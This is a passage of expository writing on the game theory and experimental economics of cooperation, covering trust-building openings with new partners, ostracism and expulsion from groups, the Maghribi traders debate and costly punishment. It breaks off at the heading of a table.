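A runner now has to sit through the opening round, which earns him 0, before there is anything to take. The pair reaches a second round with probability 0.8, and then he defects, gets 3 and leaves. He can expect 2.4 from each partner and spends 1.8 rounds on each, so he averages

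δ*b*/(1 + δ) = 2.4/1.8 = 1.33.

He would do better to stay. Deterring him lowers honest players' payoff from 2 to 1.6 a round, a loss of a fifth of the gains from cooperation, every time chance separates them from a partner.

One opening round is enough whenever δ is at least *c*/(*b* − *c*), which is 0.5 here. At δ = 0.4 one round is not enough, because residents average 0.8 and a runner averages 0.86. Relationships are then so short that everyone often starts again anyway, so one more restart is hardly a penalty.

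More opening rounds can help. An opening of *T* rounds deters running when

(*b* − *c*)(δ + δ² + … + δ^*T*) ≥ *c*.

The right-hand side is what a defector saves by defecting once. The left-hand side is what he loses by spending the next *T* rounds in the opening phase with someone new instead of earning *b* − *c* with his old partner. The powers of δ appear because the old partnership might have broken up in the meantime, and he would then have had to start again anyway.

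| δ | Opening rounds needed | Residents average | A runner averages | Share of the gains lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.60 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 84% |
| 0.35 | 3 | 0.086 | 0.085 | 96% |

If δ is one third or less, no trust-building phase is long enough. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger start to work at the same threshold when partners can't leave. Just above it, though, partners who can't leave can cooperate for the full 2 from the first round, while strangers who are free to leave must give up nearly all of that gain to prove they will stay. A trust-building phase is therefore a good answer to defect-and-run where relationships tend to last, but it is nearly useless where most of them end quickly.

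Trust-building is also better than out-for-tat at starting cooperation. Suppose a few trust-builders appear in a population of runners. They defect in the first round, stay if their partner has also stayed, and cooperate from then on. When a trust-builder meets a runner, both get 0 and the runner leaves, so the trust-builder loses nothing. When two trust-builders meet, each gets 0 in the first round and 2 in every round after that. Trust-builders earn more than runners however few they are, and Graser and colleagues show that this holds at any δ. An out-for-tat player in the same population would lose 1 to every runner she met.

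The same newcomers can enter the stable mixture of three quarters out-for-tat players and one quarter runners, where everybody earns 1.5. They exploit each out-for-tat player once, just as a runner does, and average 1.6 with each other. Pure out-for-tat, which cooperates with strangers in the first round, is therefore more fragile than the early simulations suggest. Players still leave after a defection, but they have to start cooperating later.

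### When some people needn't wait

A population wastes a good deal when everyone must wait through an opening round before cooperating. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara found that it can do better if its members follow different rules. Some cooperate from the first round, others wait one round, and each leaves a partner whose behavior doesn't match their own. The risk of getting a mismatched partner then serves part of the purpose of the opening phase.

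This needs a larger benefit than in the earlier examples, so let *b* = 10 and *c* = 1, with δ still at 0.8. If everyone waits a round before cooperating, the average payoff is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. Suppose instead that 84 percent of the players in the matching pool cooperate at once and 16 percent wait. When an early cooperator meets a player who waits, she loses 1, he gains 10, and she leaves. When two early cooperators meet, they earn 9 each a round from the start and stay together. When two players who wait meet, they earn nothing in the first round and 9 each a round afterwards. Across all these encounters, both kinds of player average about 8.6.

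Neither early cooperators nor players who wait can gain by switching. If more players cooperated early, waiting would earn more because there would be more victims. If fewer did, early cooperators would be exploited more, and waiting would earn less because victims would be scarcer. A plain runner who never stays with anybody earns about 8.4. A player who has reached the cooperative stage of a partnership has something to lose by defecting, since the next partner might be one who waits.

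Both kinds of player, even the victims, are better off than if everybody waited. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara show that this is generally true of stable mixtures like these, and that a stable mixture of three rules would be even more efficient than a stable mixture of two with the same shortest wait. Breakups happen constantly in these populations, but they are an unavoidable result of letting most people start cooperating sooner.

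However, with the payoffs used here, immediate cooperators and players who wait one round can coexist only if the benefit is at least about six times the cost, or nearly eight times at δ = 0.8. At *b* = 3, players who wait always earn more than immediate cooperators, who disappear.

Information about a stranger can help even when it can't be verified. *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* models players who can write a letter for a partner once the two have reached the cooperative stage. The next partner can't verify what the letter says, but its existence still shortens the trust-building phase and raises payoffs.

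### The cheapest sufficient hazing

In a prisoner's dilemma, players can make an opening round unrewarding only by both defecting. Most relationships offer intermediate steps, such as a small order before a large one. In *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, Berker and Conitzer (2024) asked how players should combine such steps. In their model, everyone follows the same planned sequence of actions. If one partner deviates, the other leaves, and both restart the sequence with new partners. They call the unrewarding opening a hazing period.

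One of their examples has three levels of cooperation:

| Both players choose | Each gets | A player who deviates can get |
|---|---|---|
| Defection | 4 | Nothing extra |
| Modest cooperation | 5 | 11 |
| Full cooperation | 8 | 14 |

Suppose that players care about future rounds almost as much as the present one. A plan to defect once with each new partner and then cooperate fully fails, because a player can earn 4 and then 14, leave, and repeat this with the next partner. That averages 9 per round, more than the 8 from staying. Adding one round of modest cooperation after the opening defection makes the plan stable. A player who defects after full cooperation begins gains 14 − 8 = 6, but loses (8 − 4) + (8 − 5) = 7 by going through the opening rounds again with a new partner. Additional rounds of modest cooperation would also keep the plan stable, but they would delay full cooperation unnecessarily.

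Berker and Conitzer proved that the best plan always consists of a finite hazing period followed by one payoff repeated forever, and that for sufficiently patient players this payoff is the highest that both can get by choosing the same action. At each step, the hazing a player has already gone through must outweigh what he could gain by defecting. They also explain that a punishment heavier than leaving wouldn't help, because a player threatened with something worse than a fresh start would leave and start again with someone else.

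The best hazing period is the one that deters defection with the smallest total loss. It isn't always the shortest, and it doesn't always get easier as it goes along. Suppose that deterrence requires each player to lose more than 10 in total. Players can use a step that loses them 5 at any time. They can also use a step that loses them 6, but it tempts them to defect unless they have already given up more than 4. Three steps of 5 add up to a loss of 15. A step of 5 followed by a step of 6 adds up to only 11, so in the best plan the relationship gets slightly worse before it gets better.

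Berker and Conitzer proved that finding the plan that gives up the least payoff is weakly NP-hard. It is at least as hard as deciding whether coins of given denominations can make up an exact sum, a problem with no known method that is fast in every case. This probably matters little for ordinary relationships, because the difficulty arises only when the payoffs are very large numbers.

The exact algorithms were fast on the games tested, and an approximate algorithm comes within any chosen percentage of the lowest cost. A prisoner's dilemma requires no search, because the players need only count rounds.

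Partners often have different roles, as a baker and a miller do. Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025), in *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, extended the model to such cases and found that the least wasteful hazing may treat the partners unequally. In one of their games, both players can earn 99 a round, but either could get 100 by defecting. One bad opening round is enough to deter that. Both could take 0, for a total loss of 198, or one could take 50 and the other 5, for a total loss of 143. In the second opening, one partner gives up 94 and the other only 49. Finding the least wasteful opening is NP-hard here too, although a practical exact method exists when the long-run plan maximises the partners' joint payoff.

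### Agreeing on how long to wait

All these plans assume that strangers expect the same opening. A player who cooperates in the second round loses out to a partner who waits until the third. In *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) studied which plan a population settles on when its members start with different ones and more successful plans spread.

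The payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one player exploits the other. Very patient players need two opening defections, because a single one loses them only 3 − 1 = 2, the same amount a player gains by defecting against a cooperator (5 − 3 = 2). Among the 128 possible seven-step plans whose last step repeats forever, 17 are stable. One always defects, and the other 16 begin with two defections and end in cooperation, with any mixture of moves in between.

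Russell and colleagues simulated 100,000 starting populations. The plans that the most populations settled on had longer hazing periods than necessary, and fewer populations settled on the most efficient plan as they allowed longer plans. A player who cooperates as early as possible is exposed to everyone who waits longer, and many more of the possible plans involve waiting too long than waiting just long enough.

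Their model may exaggerate this drift. When two plans clash, the partners start again with each other instead of parting, so an early cooperator meets the same exploiter at the same step every time. If partners could leave, early cooperators could find one another and stay together. Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that people will arrive on their own at the sufficient opening that sacrifices the least.

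Relationships can also restart by accident, even when both partners have kept to the plan, and honest players must then repeat the hazing. Russell and colleagues found that, with their payoffs, cooperative plans can be stable only if the chance of an accidental restart in each round is below one half. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the limit would be two thirds, which is equivalent to the earlier requirement that δ exceed one third.

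### Declining to play at all

An out-for-tat player leaves one partner to look for another, but she could also stop looking and live on what she can earn alone. Christoph Hauert, Silvia De Monte, Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund studied this option in 2002, in groups of anonymous players with no memory. Cooperators paid into a common pot, defectors paid nothing, and all participants shared the enlarged pot equally. "Loners" stayed out and took a small fixed income.

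Suppose that each contribution is 1 and that the pot triples. In a group of five, a contributor gets back 0.6 from her own contribution, so she loses 0.4. In a group of two, she gets back 1.5 and gains 0.5. When most people are loners, the groups that form are small and cooperation is worthwhile. Cooperators multiply, more people join, and the groups grow until defection becomes the better choice. Defectors then spread until taking part brings less than staying out. People withdraw, and the cycle begins again.

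Voluntary participation thus keeps defection from becoming permanent, even without punishment or reputation. In the standard version of the model, however, people are no better off in the long run than if they had all opted out. A strategy in this model spreads when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less. The loners' share ends each complete cycle where it began, so the population's average payoff over the cycle must equal the loners' income.

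The option to withdraw can also make a promise meaningless. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, Song and Han (2025) modelled pairs of players who meet once and can first agree to a non-binding commitment. If both accept, a small amount is deducted from each player's payoff. They then cooperate, defect or exit. If either exits, both get a fixed payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

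Players accepted commitments somewhat more often when they could exit afterwards, but they rarely went on to cooperate. Even a minimal cost of commitment reduced cooperation to nearly zero, and players left more often when the exit payoff was higher. An out-for-tat player leaves because of what her partner has done. Exit could not work that way here because the players met only once, so they had no earlier behaviour to respond to and no lasting partnership to lose.

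Song and Han then added an institution that rewarded players for keeping their commitments. When it rewarded only those who cooperated, a moderate reward turned a population of defectors into one of cooperators. When it also rewarded those who exited, some players committed, left at once and collected the reward. Rewarding both groups produced less cooperation, but could produce higher total payoffs when the outside option was good and the budget for rewards was small, because it didn't reward players for staying in a game they would have done better to leave.

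## The case for ostracism by a group

Defenders of ostracism argue that refusing to deal with a cheat works best when a group does it together. If a miller cheats a baker, and the baker warns the others in town, they can all refuse the miller's flour. The miller then loses every customer, while each baker gives up only one supplier.

Suppose ten bakers buy from the same miller, and each partnership is worth 2 a week to both sides. With δ = 0.8, one baker's future business is worth 8 to him. If he could gain 12 by spoiling an unusually large order, the threat of losing that customer would not deter him, but the threat of losing all ten, worth 80, would. Shared refusal can therefore protect larger deals than one customer's exit can. Each baker who refuses gives up at most 8, and less if she can find another honest miller.

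This calculation assumes that the other nine bakers find out what he did and then turn him away, even though he might have served them well.

### Expulsion when everyone knows the end

Among selfish players, the threat to defect in return fails if everyone knows which round will be the last. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round. Since they will all defect then anyway, they can't use the threat of defection to enforce cooperation in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) showed that a group can escape this problem if it can expel its members.

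In one model of ostracism, the members of a group produce something together, and each extra cooperator makes the others better off. Members see who has defected and can vote to expel anyone before the next round. Voting does not lower the voter's payoff, one vote is enough to expel someone, and expulsion lasts one round. An expelled player does worse than a member of a group in which everybody defects.

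Suppose five people work together for three weeks. Contributing costs a member 1 and gives each of the five, including the contributor, 0.6. If all contribute, each earns 5 × 0.6 − 1 = 2 a week. A member who doesn't contribute while the others do earns 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, so the temptation is 0.4. If nobody contributes, everyone earns 0. An expelled member loses 1.5 for the week.

In week 3 nobody contributes, because no penalty can follow. Each member earns 0 however many are left, so the group loses nothing by expelling anyone who defected in week 2 at the start of week 3. A member considering defecting in week 2 therefore compares a gain of 0.4 with a loss of 1.5, and contributes.

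Defecting in week 1 is worse still. The defector gains 0.4, but he is expelled in week 2 and loses 1.5 that week instead of earning 2. Expelling him also deprives each of the others of the 0.6 they would have gained from his contribution that week. They vote against him anyway, because the group's rule is to expel anyone who fails to vote against a defector, and a member who abstained would lose 1.5 in week 3. Abstaining wouldn't save the contribution either, since one vote is enough to expel him.

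The argument works for any number of rounds, and in much the same way if expulsion needs a majority or is permanent. But it depends on selfish members voting in the last week, when they are indifferent between voting and not voting. There is also a second equilibrium, in which everybody always defects and nobody votes. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen remove both problems by adding "a little morality", a slight satisfaction in expelling a wrongdoer. Members then prefer to vote in the last week, and cooperation until that week becomes the only equilibrium. But if voting carried a small fee, selfish members wouldn't pay it in the last week, and the threat of expulsion would unravel backward through the earlier weeks.

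### Why a victim may keep quiet

In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model, every player sees every defection. In most trades, only the two partners know what happened, so the group depends on the victim to report a defection. In *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (2016), Ali and Miller asked whether a self-interested victim would report it.

In the main example, Ann, Bob and Carol each have a separate partnership with each of the other two. Partners meet at random times, and the third person sees neither the meeting nor its result. Each partner chooses an effort *a*, which costs *a*² and gives the other *a* + *a*². If both make the effort, each gains *a*. If only one shirks, the shirker gains *a* + *a*². Greater effort is better for both, but it also makes shirking more tempting.

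Suppose people discount the future so heavily that all later meetings with a partner are worth as much as one meeting today. If only the victim responds to shirking, partners can sustain an effort of at most 1. At that effort, a partner who works gets 1 today and 1 from later meetings, while a partner who shirks gets 1 + 1² = 2 today and nothing later. At any higher effort, shirking would yield more than working.

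Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each work with the other two. If everyone had to disclose all past dealings, anyone who shirked would lose both partners, and ostracism would double the highest effort they could sustain, from 1 when each pair relies on its own punishments to 2. At an effort of 2, working brings 2 today and 2 later from each partnership, for a total of 6, while shirking brings 2 + 2² = 6 today and nothing later. If Ann can hide her own guilt but Bob always reports it, the limit falls to 1.25, because Ann may reach Carol before Bob does and cheat her as well.

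But Bob can also choose what to tell others. Suppose that everyone makes an effort of 1.25, Ann has just cheated Bob, and Bob now meets Carol, who doesn't know about it. If he tells her, they both shun Ann forever. That leaves only the partnership between Bob and Carol, which can sustain an effort of 1 and is worth 2 to him. If he keeps quiet, Carol makes an effort of 1.25, and he can shirk and take 1.25 + 1.25² = 2.81, so he does better to say nothing and cheat her.

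Bob has already lost Ann as a partner, so he has less to lose by misbehaving, and Carol doesn't know it. He therefore has a reason to lie to her, even though he isn't protecting Ann or afraid of her. He will tell the truth only if the usual effort is no higher than 1, a level he and Carol could have sustained without any ostracism. Ali and Miller prove that in larger groups, too, permanent ostracism never gives anyone more than two-party enforcement would. A similar limit applies if the group rewards victims for reporting.

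### Why readmission makes ostracism stronger

Ali and Miller's proposed solution is to let the guilty back in. If Ann will eventually return, Bob still has a future with her. Cheating Carol would put that future at risk too, since he would then have to wait for his own readmission. This gives him a reason to behave well towards Carol, and so to tell her the truth.

Ali and Miller prove that temporary ostracism can do better than permanent ostracism if people are patient enough or the group is large enough. With the discounting used above, four members are enough. In their scheme, each guilty member returns at a separate random time. If the group forgave everyone at once, the scheme would do no better than two-party enforcement, because Bob could cheat Carol and still return when Ann did. For three players, they describe a version in which a guilty member earns readmission by working while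 the partner shirks.

The theorem against permanent ostracism depends on meetings being secret. If everyone knew that Bob and Ann had met, his silence would be suspicious, and permanent ostracism would work again. Traders could make their meetings known by filing a signed and dated notice before each deal, provided they could also prove what happened in it.

Real victims may be less calculating than Bob. Kamei and Putterman (2015) ran a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which nobody could gain materially by reporting a partner. Most cooperators still paid to report a partner who had defected when the report could reduce the defector's future gains and help the next partner. This weakens the assumption that victims stay silent. But Bob's temptation grows with the size of the deal he could exploit, and laboratory stakes can't show how many people would resist a large temptation.

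### Voting people out of a group

Experiments on expulsion usually use a public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common account that benefits everyone. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) put 128 students in groups of 16. In each of 15 rounds, every student received 10 experimental dollars. A dollar in the common account paid 0.20 to each member, so it produced 3.20 for the full group but cost the contributor a net 0.80.

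In the expulsion games, members saw each other's contributions after every round except the last and could vote to remove anyone. If at least half voted against the same person, that person moved permanently to a second group, where members received only 5 dollars a round. Everyone who voted for a successful expulsion paid a quarter of an experimental dollar.

| Game | Contributed in round 1 | Contributed later | Average number expelled |
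|---|---|---|---|
| No expulsion | 67% | 31% in round 3, 8% in round 15 | – |
| Expulsion, after a game without it | 83% | Nearly 98% in round 12 | 4.5 |
| Expulsion, as the first game | 87% | 90–94% up to round 14 | 2.25 |
| Expulsion, for the second time | 95% | 100% in rounds 10 to 13 | 1.25 |

The last three rows include only contributions by members still in the original group. Everyone the voters expelled was either the lowest contributor or a next-lowest one expelled at the same time. Votes also worked as warnings, since members who received too few to be expelled usually gave more in the next round.

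Participants paid the fee to vote, which purely selfish players who knew each other to be selfish would never have done. If no one had paid, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's argument would have failed. Participants even expelled some late defectors after round 14, when no votes remained and expulsion could not raise the voters' earnings. Many of them seem to have had the small degree of morality that the argument requires.

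Contributions dropped sharply in round 15, however, when nobody could vote to expel anyone. Cinyabuguma and colleagues call this the "dark side" of expulsion, because people contributed mainly out of fear and had little chance to learn whether they could trust each other without the threat.

### What the group loses with an expelled member

Expulsion also removes whatever the outcast would have contributed. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen mention that ancient Athens ostracised some of its most dynamic leaders, and that Amsterdam lost Spinoza. In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, expelled members had contributed just over 6 dollars on average in their last round. If they had stayed and kept giving that much, each remaining member would have earned another 1.20 dollars a round. Even counting the outcasts, average earnings were still higher in all 12 games with expulsion than in any of the four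 without it.

Expelling one member matters more in a small group than in a group of 16. Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005), in *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, used groups of six. The 96 students received 10 tokens a round, and each token put in the common account paid 0.6 tokens to every member. Six full contributors would earn 36 tokens each, but if one were expelled, the remaining five would earn 30 each.

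Expulsion took three votes in a group of five or six, two in a group of three or four, and one in a group of two. Expelled members kept their 10 tokens a round but got nothing from the common account.

Members expelled 33 of the 96 students, nine of them after the first round. Those who remained contributed more than 80 percent of their tokens after the early rounds. Even with outcasts counted as contributing nothing, the average was about 70 percent, while contributions in the ordinary game fell steeply. Average earnings rose despite the smaller groups. The working paper reports a significant gain, but Maier-Rigaud and colleagues' 2010 article reports only a positive one, so it is safer to conclude that expulsion at least did not lower average earnings. Paying to fine free-riders also raises contributions, but the fines often use up the gains.

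### Gossip and exclusion among changing partners

In both of those experiments, a computer showed the whole group what each member had contributed. In *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, 2014), participants had to rely on each other's reports. The 216 participants played in groups of four that changed every round, and no two people met twice in the same game. Each person received 10 points a round, and the experimenters doubled whatever the group put into a common fund and divided it equally among the four members.

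Everyone played three versions of the game, with six rounds each. In the basic version, nobody could pass on information. In the gossip version, each player could send a note about one groupmate to that person's next group. In the third version, the next group could also vote, after reading the notes, to exclude one person for a round. Two votes were enough, and the excluded person earned nothing.

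Participants contributed an average of 17.5 out of a possible 60 points in the basic version, 29.8 with gossip, and 42.9 with gossip and exclusion. The last average is the highest even though it counts excluded players as contributing zero, and exclusion affected 15 percent of turns. Contributions fell over time in the first two versions and rose in the third. Groups never excluded their highest contributors.

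Exclusion lowered earnings at first because it left fewer people to contribute. The third version did not produce the highest individual earnings until round 5, or the highest group earnings until round 6. A group that expects to meet only a few times might do better without exclusion.

Players who came back after an exclusion gave 2.86 points more than before, while the others gave 0.26 more. This supports Ali and Miller's case for readmission, since the group regained a useful member. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because excluded players had started low and the others were often too close to 10 to rise much further.

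Participants in the third version took 82 percent of their opportunities to send a note, mostly to warn about selfish players. But they would not be playing next with the people they warned, so they could not do what Bob does to Carol. The experiment shows that people will readily warn strangers when they have nothing to gain by staying silent.

### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical case is that of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They relied on agents in distant ports, who could steal the goods or lie about the sale price. Greif (1993) argued in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* that the traders solved this problem through a coalition. An agent who cheated one merchant could expect to lose the business of the others, because the merchants shared news by letter.

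The evidence comes from the Cairo Geniza, a store of old papers in a synagogue in Fustat. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, counts 818 published documents about the affairs of known traders. Most are letters between merchants and agents, and 26 are court documents. Greif contrasts these traders with the twelfth-century Genoese, who depended more on courts and on each merchant's own dealings with an agent.

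One of Greif's main examples is Abūn ben Sadaqa, a Jerusalem trader accused of embezzling a Maghribi trader's money. According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily cancelled their dealings with him. Abūn complained in a letter that nobody in the region would join him in trade and that a correspondent was ashamed to receive his letters.

In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie reject this account. They argue that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents, and that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. In Abūn's case, they point to an accusation made in court and a charge of robbing the government. They find reprimands from 315 miles away but none from Sicily.

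Greif replies that the word translated as "court" is *majlis*, which could mean any hall where people gathered, and that Abūn only feared trouble with the authorities. He also says he never denied that the Maghribis used courts. His argument depends on whether a court could make a distant agent trustworthy in advance, when the merchant couldn't see what the agent did. By his count, the works that Edwards and Ogilvie cite contain only four disputes about agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones.

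That small number somewhat supports Greif, because court papers are the largest group of historical documents in the Geniza, and frequent lawsuits against agents should have left more records. Edwards and Ogilvie answer that the surviving papers are too unrepresentative to measure how much the traders relied on the law. If so, the papers are also weak evidence of how much the traders relied on reputation.

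The two sides disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some traders formed a network of trusted associates who helped enforce contracts informally. The historian Jessica Goldberg (2012) describes merchants who used both gossip and legal mechanisms. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein, in *Revisiting the Maghribi Traders (again)*, suggests that social network analysis can also explain their everyday conduct. The letters show that an accused trader could lose business with people he had never harmed, but it is much less certain that the whole community expected its members to refuse to deal with him.

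### When the group excludes an innocent person

Abūn's story also shows a danger of ostracism. Greif quotes Goldberg's finding that Abūn cleared his name but had little success in rebuilding his network. Another Maghribi trader, Sumhun ben Da'ud, suffered for someone else's failure. He had asked a correspondent in Fustat to pay two of his creditors there. Reason's *Trading on Reputation* recounts that the correspondent didn't pay, and the creditors sent letters around the Mediterranean condemning Sumhun.

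Sharing a refusal multiplies the harm from such mistakes. If one baker wrongly blames the miller for damp flour and leaves, the miller loses trade worth 8. If nine other bakers believe her and leave too, he loses 80. This danger is largely absent from the models, because Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's players see every defection for themselves, and Ali and Miller's players can hide past dealings but cannot invent them.

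The experiments are only mildly reassuring. Cinyabuguma and colleagues' participants could check the figures, so nobody could make a false report, yet a few still voted against high contributors. Feinberg and colleagues' participants could have lied in their notes, but they had little to gain by it, unlike a miller who spreads a story about a competitor.

Defenders can reply that a group needn't act on one complaint. It can require several reports, hear the accused, or use a court to establish the facts and leave the penalty to the merchants. Greif thinks the Maghribis' courts made dishonesty public and helped to define it. Readmitting people also limits the damage from an error. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues note that even the original Athenian ostracism sent people away for ten years, not for life.

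### Rivals, outsiders and bad customs

A group may also exclude people who have cheated nobody. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's argument holds only if members lose something when a cooperator leaves. Competing sellers usually gain when one of them leaves, so the difficulty is to stop them from expelling each other without cause. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen give the example of American medicine, where doctors associated with price-cutting and group health plans faced suspended licences, expulsion from medical societies and loss of hospital privileges, even though patients would have welcomed the lower prices.

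The threat of exclusion can sustain even a custom that harms every member. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen describe six people who choose twice between a customary act and a better one. Each gets 100 a round if all choose the better act, but only 25 if all follow the custom. Suppose the group expels anyone who breaks the custom in the first round, who then gets −150 in the second. Someone who breaks it alone gets 40 − 150 = −110. Someone who conforms gets 25 in the first round and 100 in the second, when no threat remains and everybody chooses the better act. Everyone therefore conforms in the first round and ends up with 125, instead of the 200 they would each get if all chose the better act both times.

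Employers could refuse to hire Black workers, even if each would prefer to hire them, because each fears losing trade with the rest. Defenders of ostracism can fairly answer that any penalty strong enough to enforce a good rule can enforce a bad one. But a victim who acts alone in leaving a partner needs no common rule, and so cannot impose one on anyone else.

### Whether ostracism is punishment by another name

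Hirshleifer and Rasmusen themselves present ostracism as a new form of retaliation, and they count imprisonment and execution as versions of ostracism. If they are right, ostracism has the usual problem of punishment that burdens the punisher, which is that each member would prefer to leave it to the others.

Baumard, by contrast, reviews the hunter-gatherer evidence and counts avoiding a cheat as self-interested partner choice rather than punishment. Some expulsions fit this description. In the highlands of nineteenth-century Albania, clans had to avenge wrongs done to their members, and a reckless man could draw all his relatives into a blood feud. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen report that clans sometimes expelled such men and were then no longer liable for the men's actions. Expulsion therefore protected the relatives regardless of how it affected the man expelled.

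The voters in Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, paid a fee to exclude someone and gave up the outcast's future contributions, and in the late rounds they could expect nothing in return. Their exclusion was a form of costly punishment. Whether a refusal is costly punishment depends on what the refuser expects from the person she turns away. A baker who thinks the miller will cheat her loses nothing by refusing him. If she believes he has reformed but still refuses because the other bakers do, she gives up a good trade to punish him, and she may start buying from him again as soon as nobody is watching.

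## The case for retaliation

Exit, partner choice and ostracism hurt a defector only if he wanted something from the people who refuse to deal with him, and defenders of retaliation point out that he often doesn't. Some defectors take what they want without asking, some share in a good that nobody can keep from them, and some can easily replace every partner they lose. In these cases somebody has to make the defector worse off directly, and she usually leaves herself worse off too.

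### Where leaving fails

Suppose the baker's town has only one mill, and the next is two days away by cart. If the miller sends her gritty flour, she can't credibly threaten to leave, because without flour she must close the shop. She can still retaliate by holding back her own side of the bargain. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, matched people with either a generous co-player or an "extortioner", whose rule secured it an excessive share of the gains. The extortioners earned more than each of their human opponents. But the people refused to cooperate fully, which reduced their own earnings and reduced the extortioners' earnings more, so extortion earned less than generosity did.

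Holding back works badly when many people share a good. Sigmund's *Punish or perish?* describes a game in which six players get 10 dollars each and can put the money into a common pool. The experimenter triples the pool and divides it equally among the players. If everybody contributes, each ends up with 30 dollars. If one player keeps his money, he ends up with 35 dollars and the others with 25.

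If one contributor retaliates by keeping her money in the next round, she costs the defector 5 dollars, but she also costs each of the other four contributors 5. If players can instead pay 1 dollar to take 3 from a person of their choice, two contributors can reduce the defector's 35 dollars to 29, less than he would have earned by contributing, and the other three contributors lose nothing. If the good were a sea wall, a contributor who moved away would not hurt the defector at all, since the wall would still protect him.

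Other defectors can harm people who never agreed to deal with them. Suppose a tanner upstream of the bakery tips his waste into the river. If he doesn't trade with the baker, she has no trade to withdraw. Nor does the victim of a thief. Ostracism by the whole town might still work on the tanner if he needs its trade, but otherwise people have to confront him, and they are often reluctant to do so. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, cite a survey about littering in which fear of retaliation was the most common reason people gave for not confronting the culprit.

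Finally, a victim who leaves may only pass the defector on to someone else. Suppose a miller cheats a new baker each week. He gains 3 each time, while each baker loses 1 and leaves. If one baker gives up another 1 to do him 3 worth of damage, he gains nothing from cheating her, whereas dealing honestly would have gained him 2. If he then reforms, the next baker is 3 better off, because she gains 2 instead of losing 1, but the baker who punished him gets none of that benefit.

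### Paying to punish strangers

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether people would make that sacrifice. In Sigmund's account of their experiment, published in *Nature* in 2002, groups played six rounds of a common-pool game without fines, then six with them. Players had to pay a fee to fine someone, and the fine went to the experimenters. The groups changed after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. A punisher might therefore turn a free-rider into a contributor, but only other people would benefit.

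People punished others anyway, mostly free-riders. The threat of fines immediately raised average contributions from slightly over half of what players had to close to 60 percent. Over later rounds, contributions fell when nobody could punish and rose quickly when people could, reaching almost 100 percent according to Sigmund's summary of this experiment and an earlier one by the same researchers.

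These gains were expensive. If a player pays 1 to take 3 from the target, each punishment destroys 4, and average income was usually lower in rounds with fines than in rounds without them. Sigmund responds that once most players cooperate, they should rarely need to punish because the threat is enough, but six rounds leave little time for those savings to build up.

The punishers' motives are less clear. In a later experiment that Sigmund describes, a lottery replaced the common pool, so the richer players had done nothing wrong. Many people still paid to reduce the top incomes, by about as much as others had fined low contributors. This suggests that some "punishment" simply reflects a dislike of inequality. But when the fee equaled the fine, so that punishing did not narrow the gap between punisher and punished, contributors still punished defectors and more than doubled their spending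 on fines. Defectors rarely punished anyone.

### Who pays for the punishing

As with expulsion, each member of a group would prefer to leave the punishing to the others, which theorists call second-order free-riding. Sigmund explains that this causes trouble whether punishers are rare or common. A few punishers among many defectors must punish constantly and use up their resources. When nearly everybody punishes, defectors do badly, but contributors who don't punish do at least as well as those who do. These non-punishers can multiply until too few punishers remain to keep defectors out. Punishing the non-punishers raises the same problem again, and experimenters have found little sign that people do it.

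The problem may be smaller in practice than in theory. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (2018) reports that people who habitually contribute nothing when nobody can punish them contributed more under the threat of punishment. They then punished those who had given less than they had, and did so about as much as habitual cooperators. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, successive "generations" of participants played the same game. In one series with a fee of 1 cent, punishment died out by the fourth generation but then returned, and three to seven participants in each generation chose to punish.

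Neither experiment explains how punishers could get started in a population of defectors. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, found that punishers could do so if people were free to stay out. They added punishers, who contribute and fine defectors, to the "loners" model, in which people can opt out for a small fixed income. In their main example, up to five people play, a contribution costs 1, and the pool triples. A fine takes 1 from a defector and costs the punisher 0.3. Abstainers earn 1, while members of a group earn 2 each if everyone contributes and 0 if nobody does.

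A lone punisher in a group with four defectors gets 0.6 back from her contribution and pays 1.2 in fees, which leaves her with −1.6, while each defector gets −0.4. Her strategy cannot spread there. Among abstainers, she finds nobody to play with and earns 1, the same as everyone else. Once a second punisher appears and the two meet, each earns 2, and others begin to copy them. When punishers are common, a defector who joins four of them shares in the pool but pays four fines and ends up with −1.6, while each punisher still earns 1.1.

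Non-punishing cooperators can still slowly displace punishers by chance. Defectors then exploit the cooperators until people withdraw, which gives punishers another chance to spread. The table shows the share of time a population of 100 spends in each state when people mostly imitate those who earn more and very rarely try something new.

| Rules | Punishers | Cooperators who don't punish | Defectors | Abstainers |
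|---|---|---|---|---|
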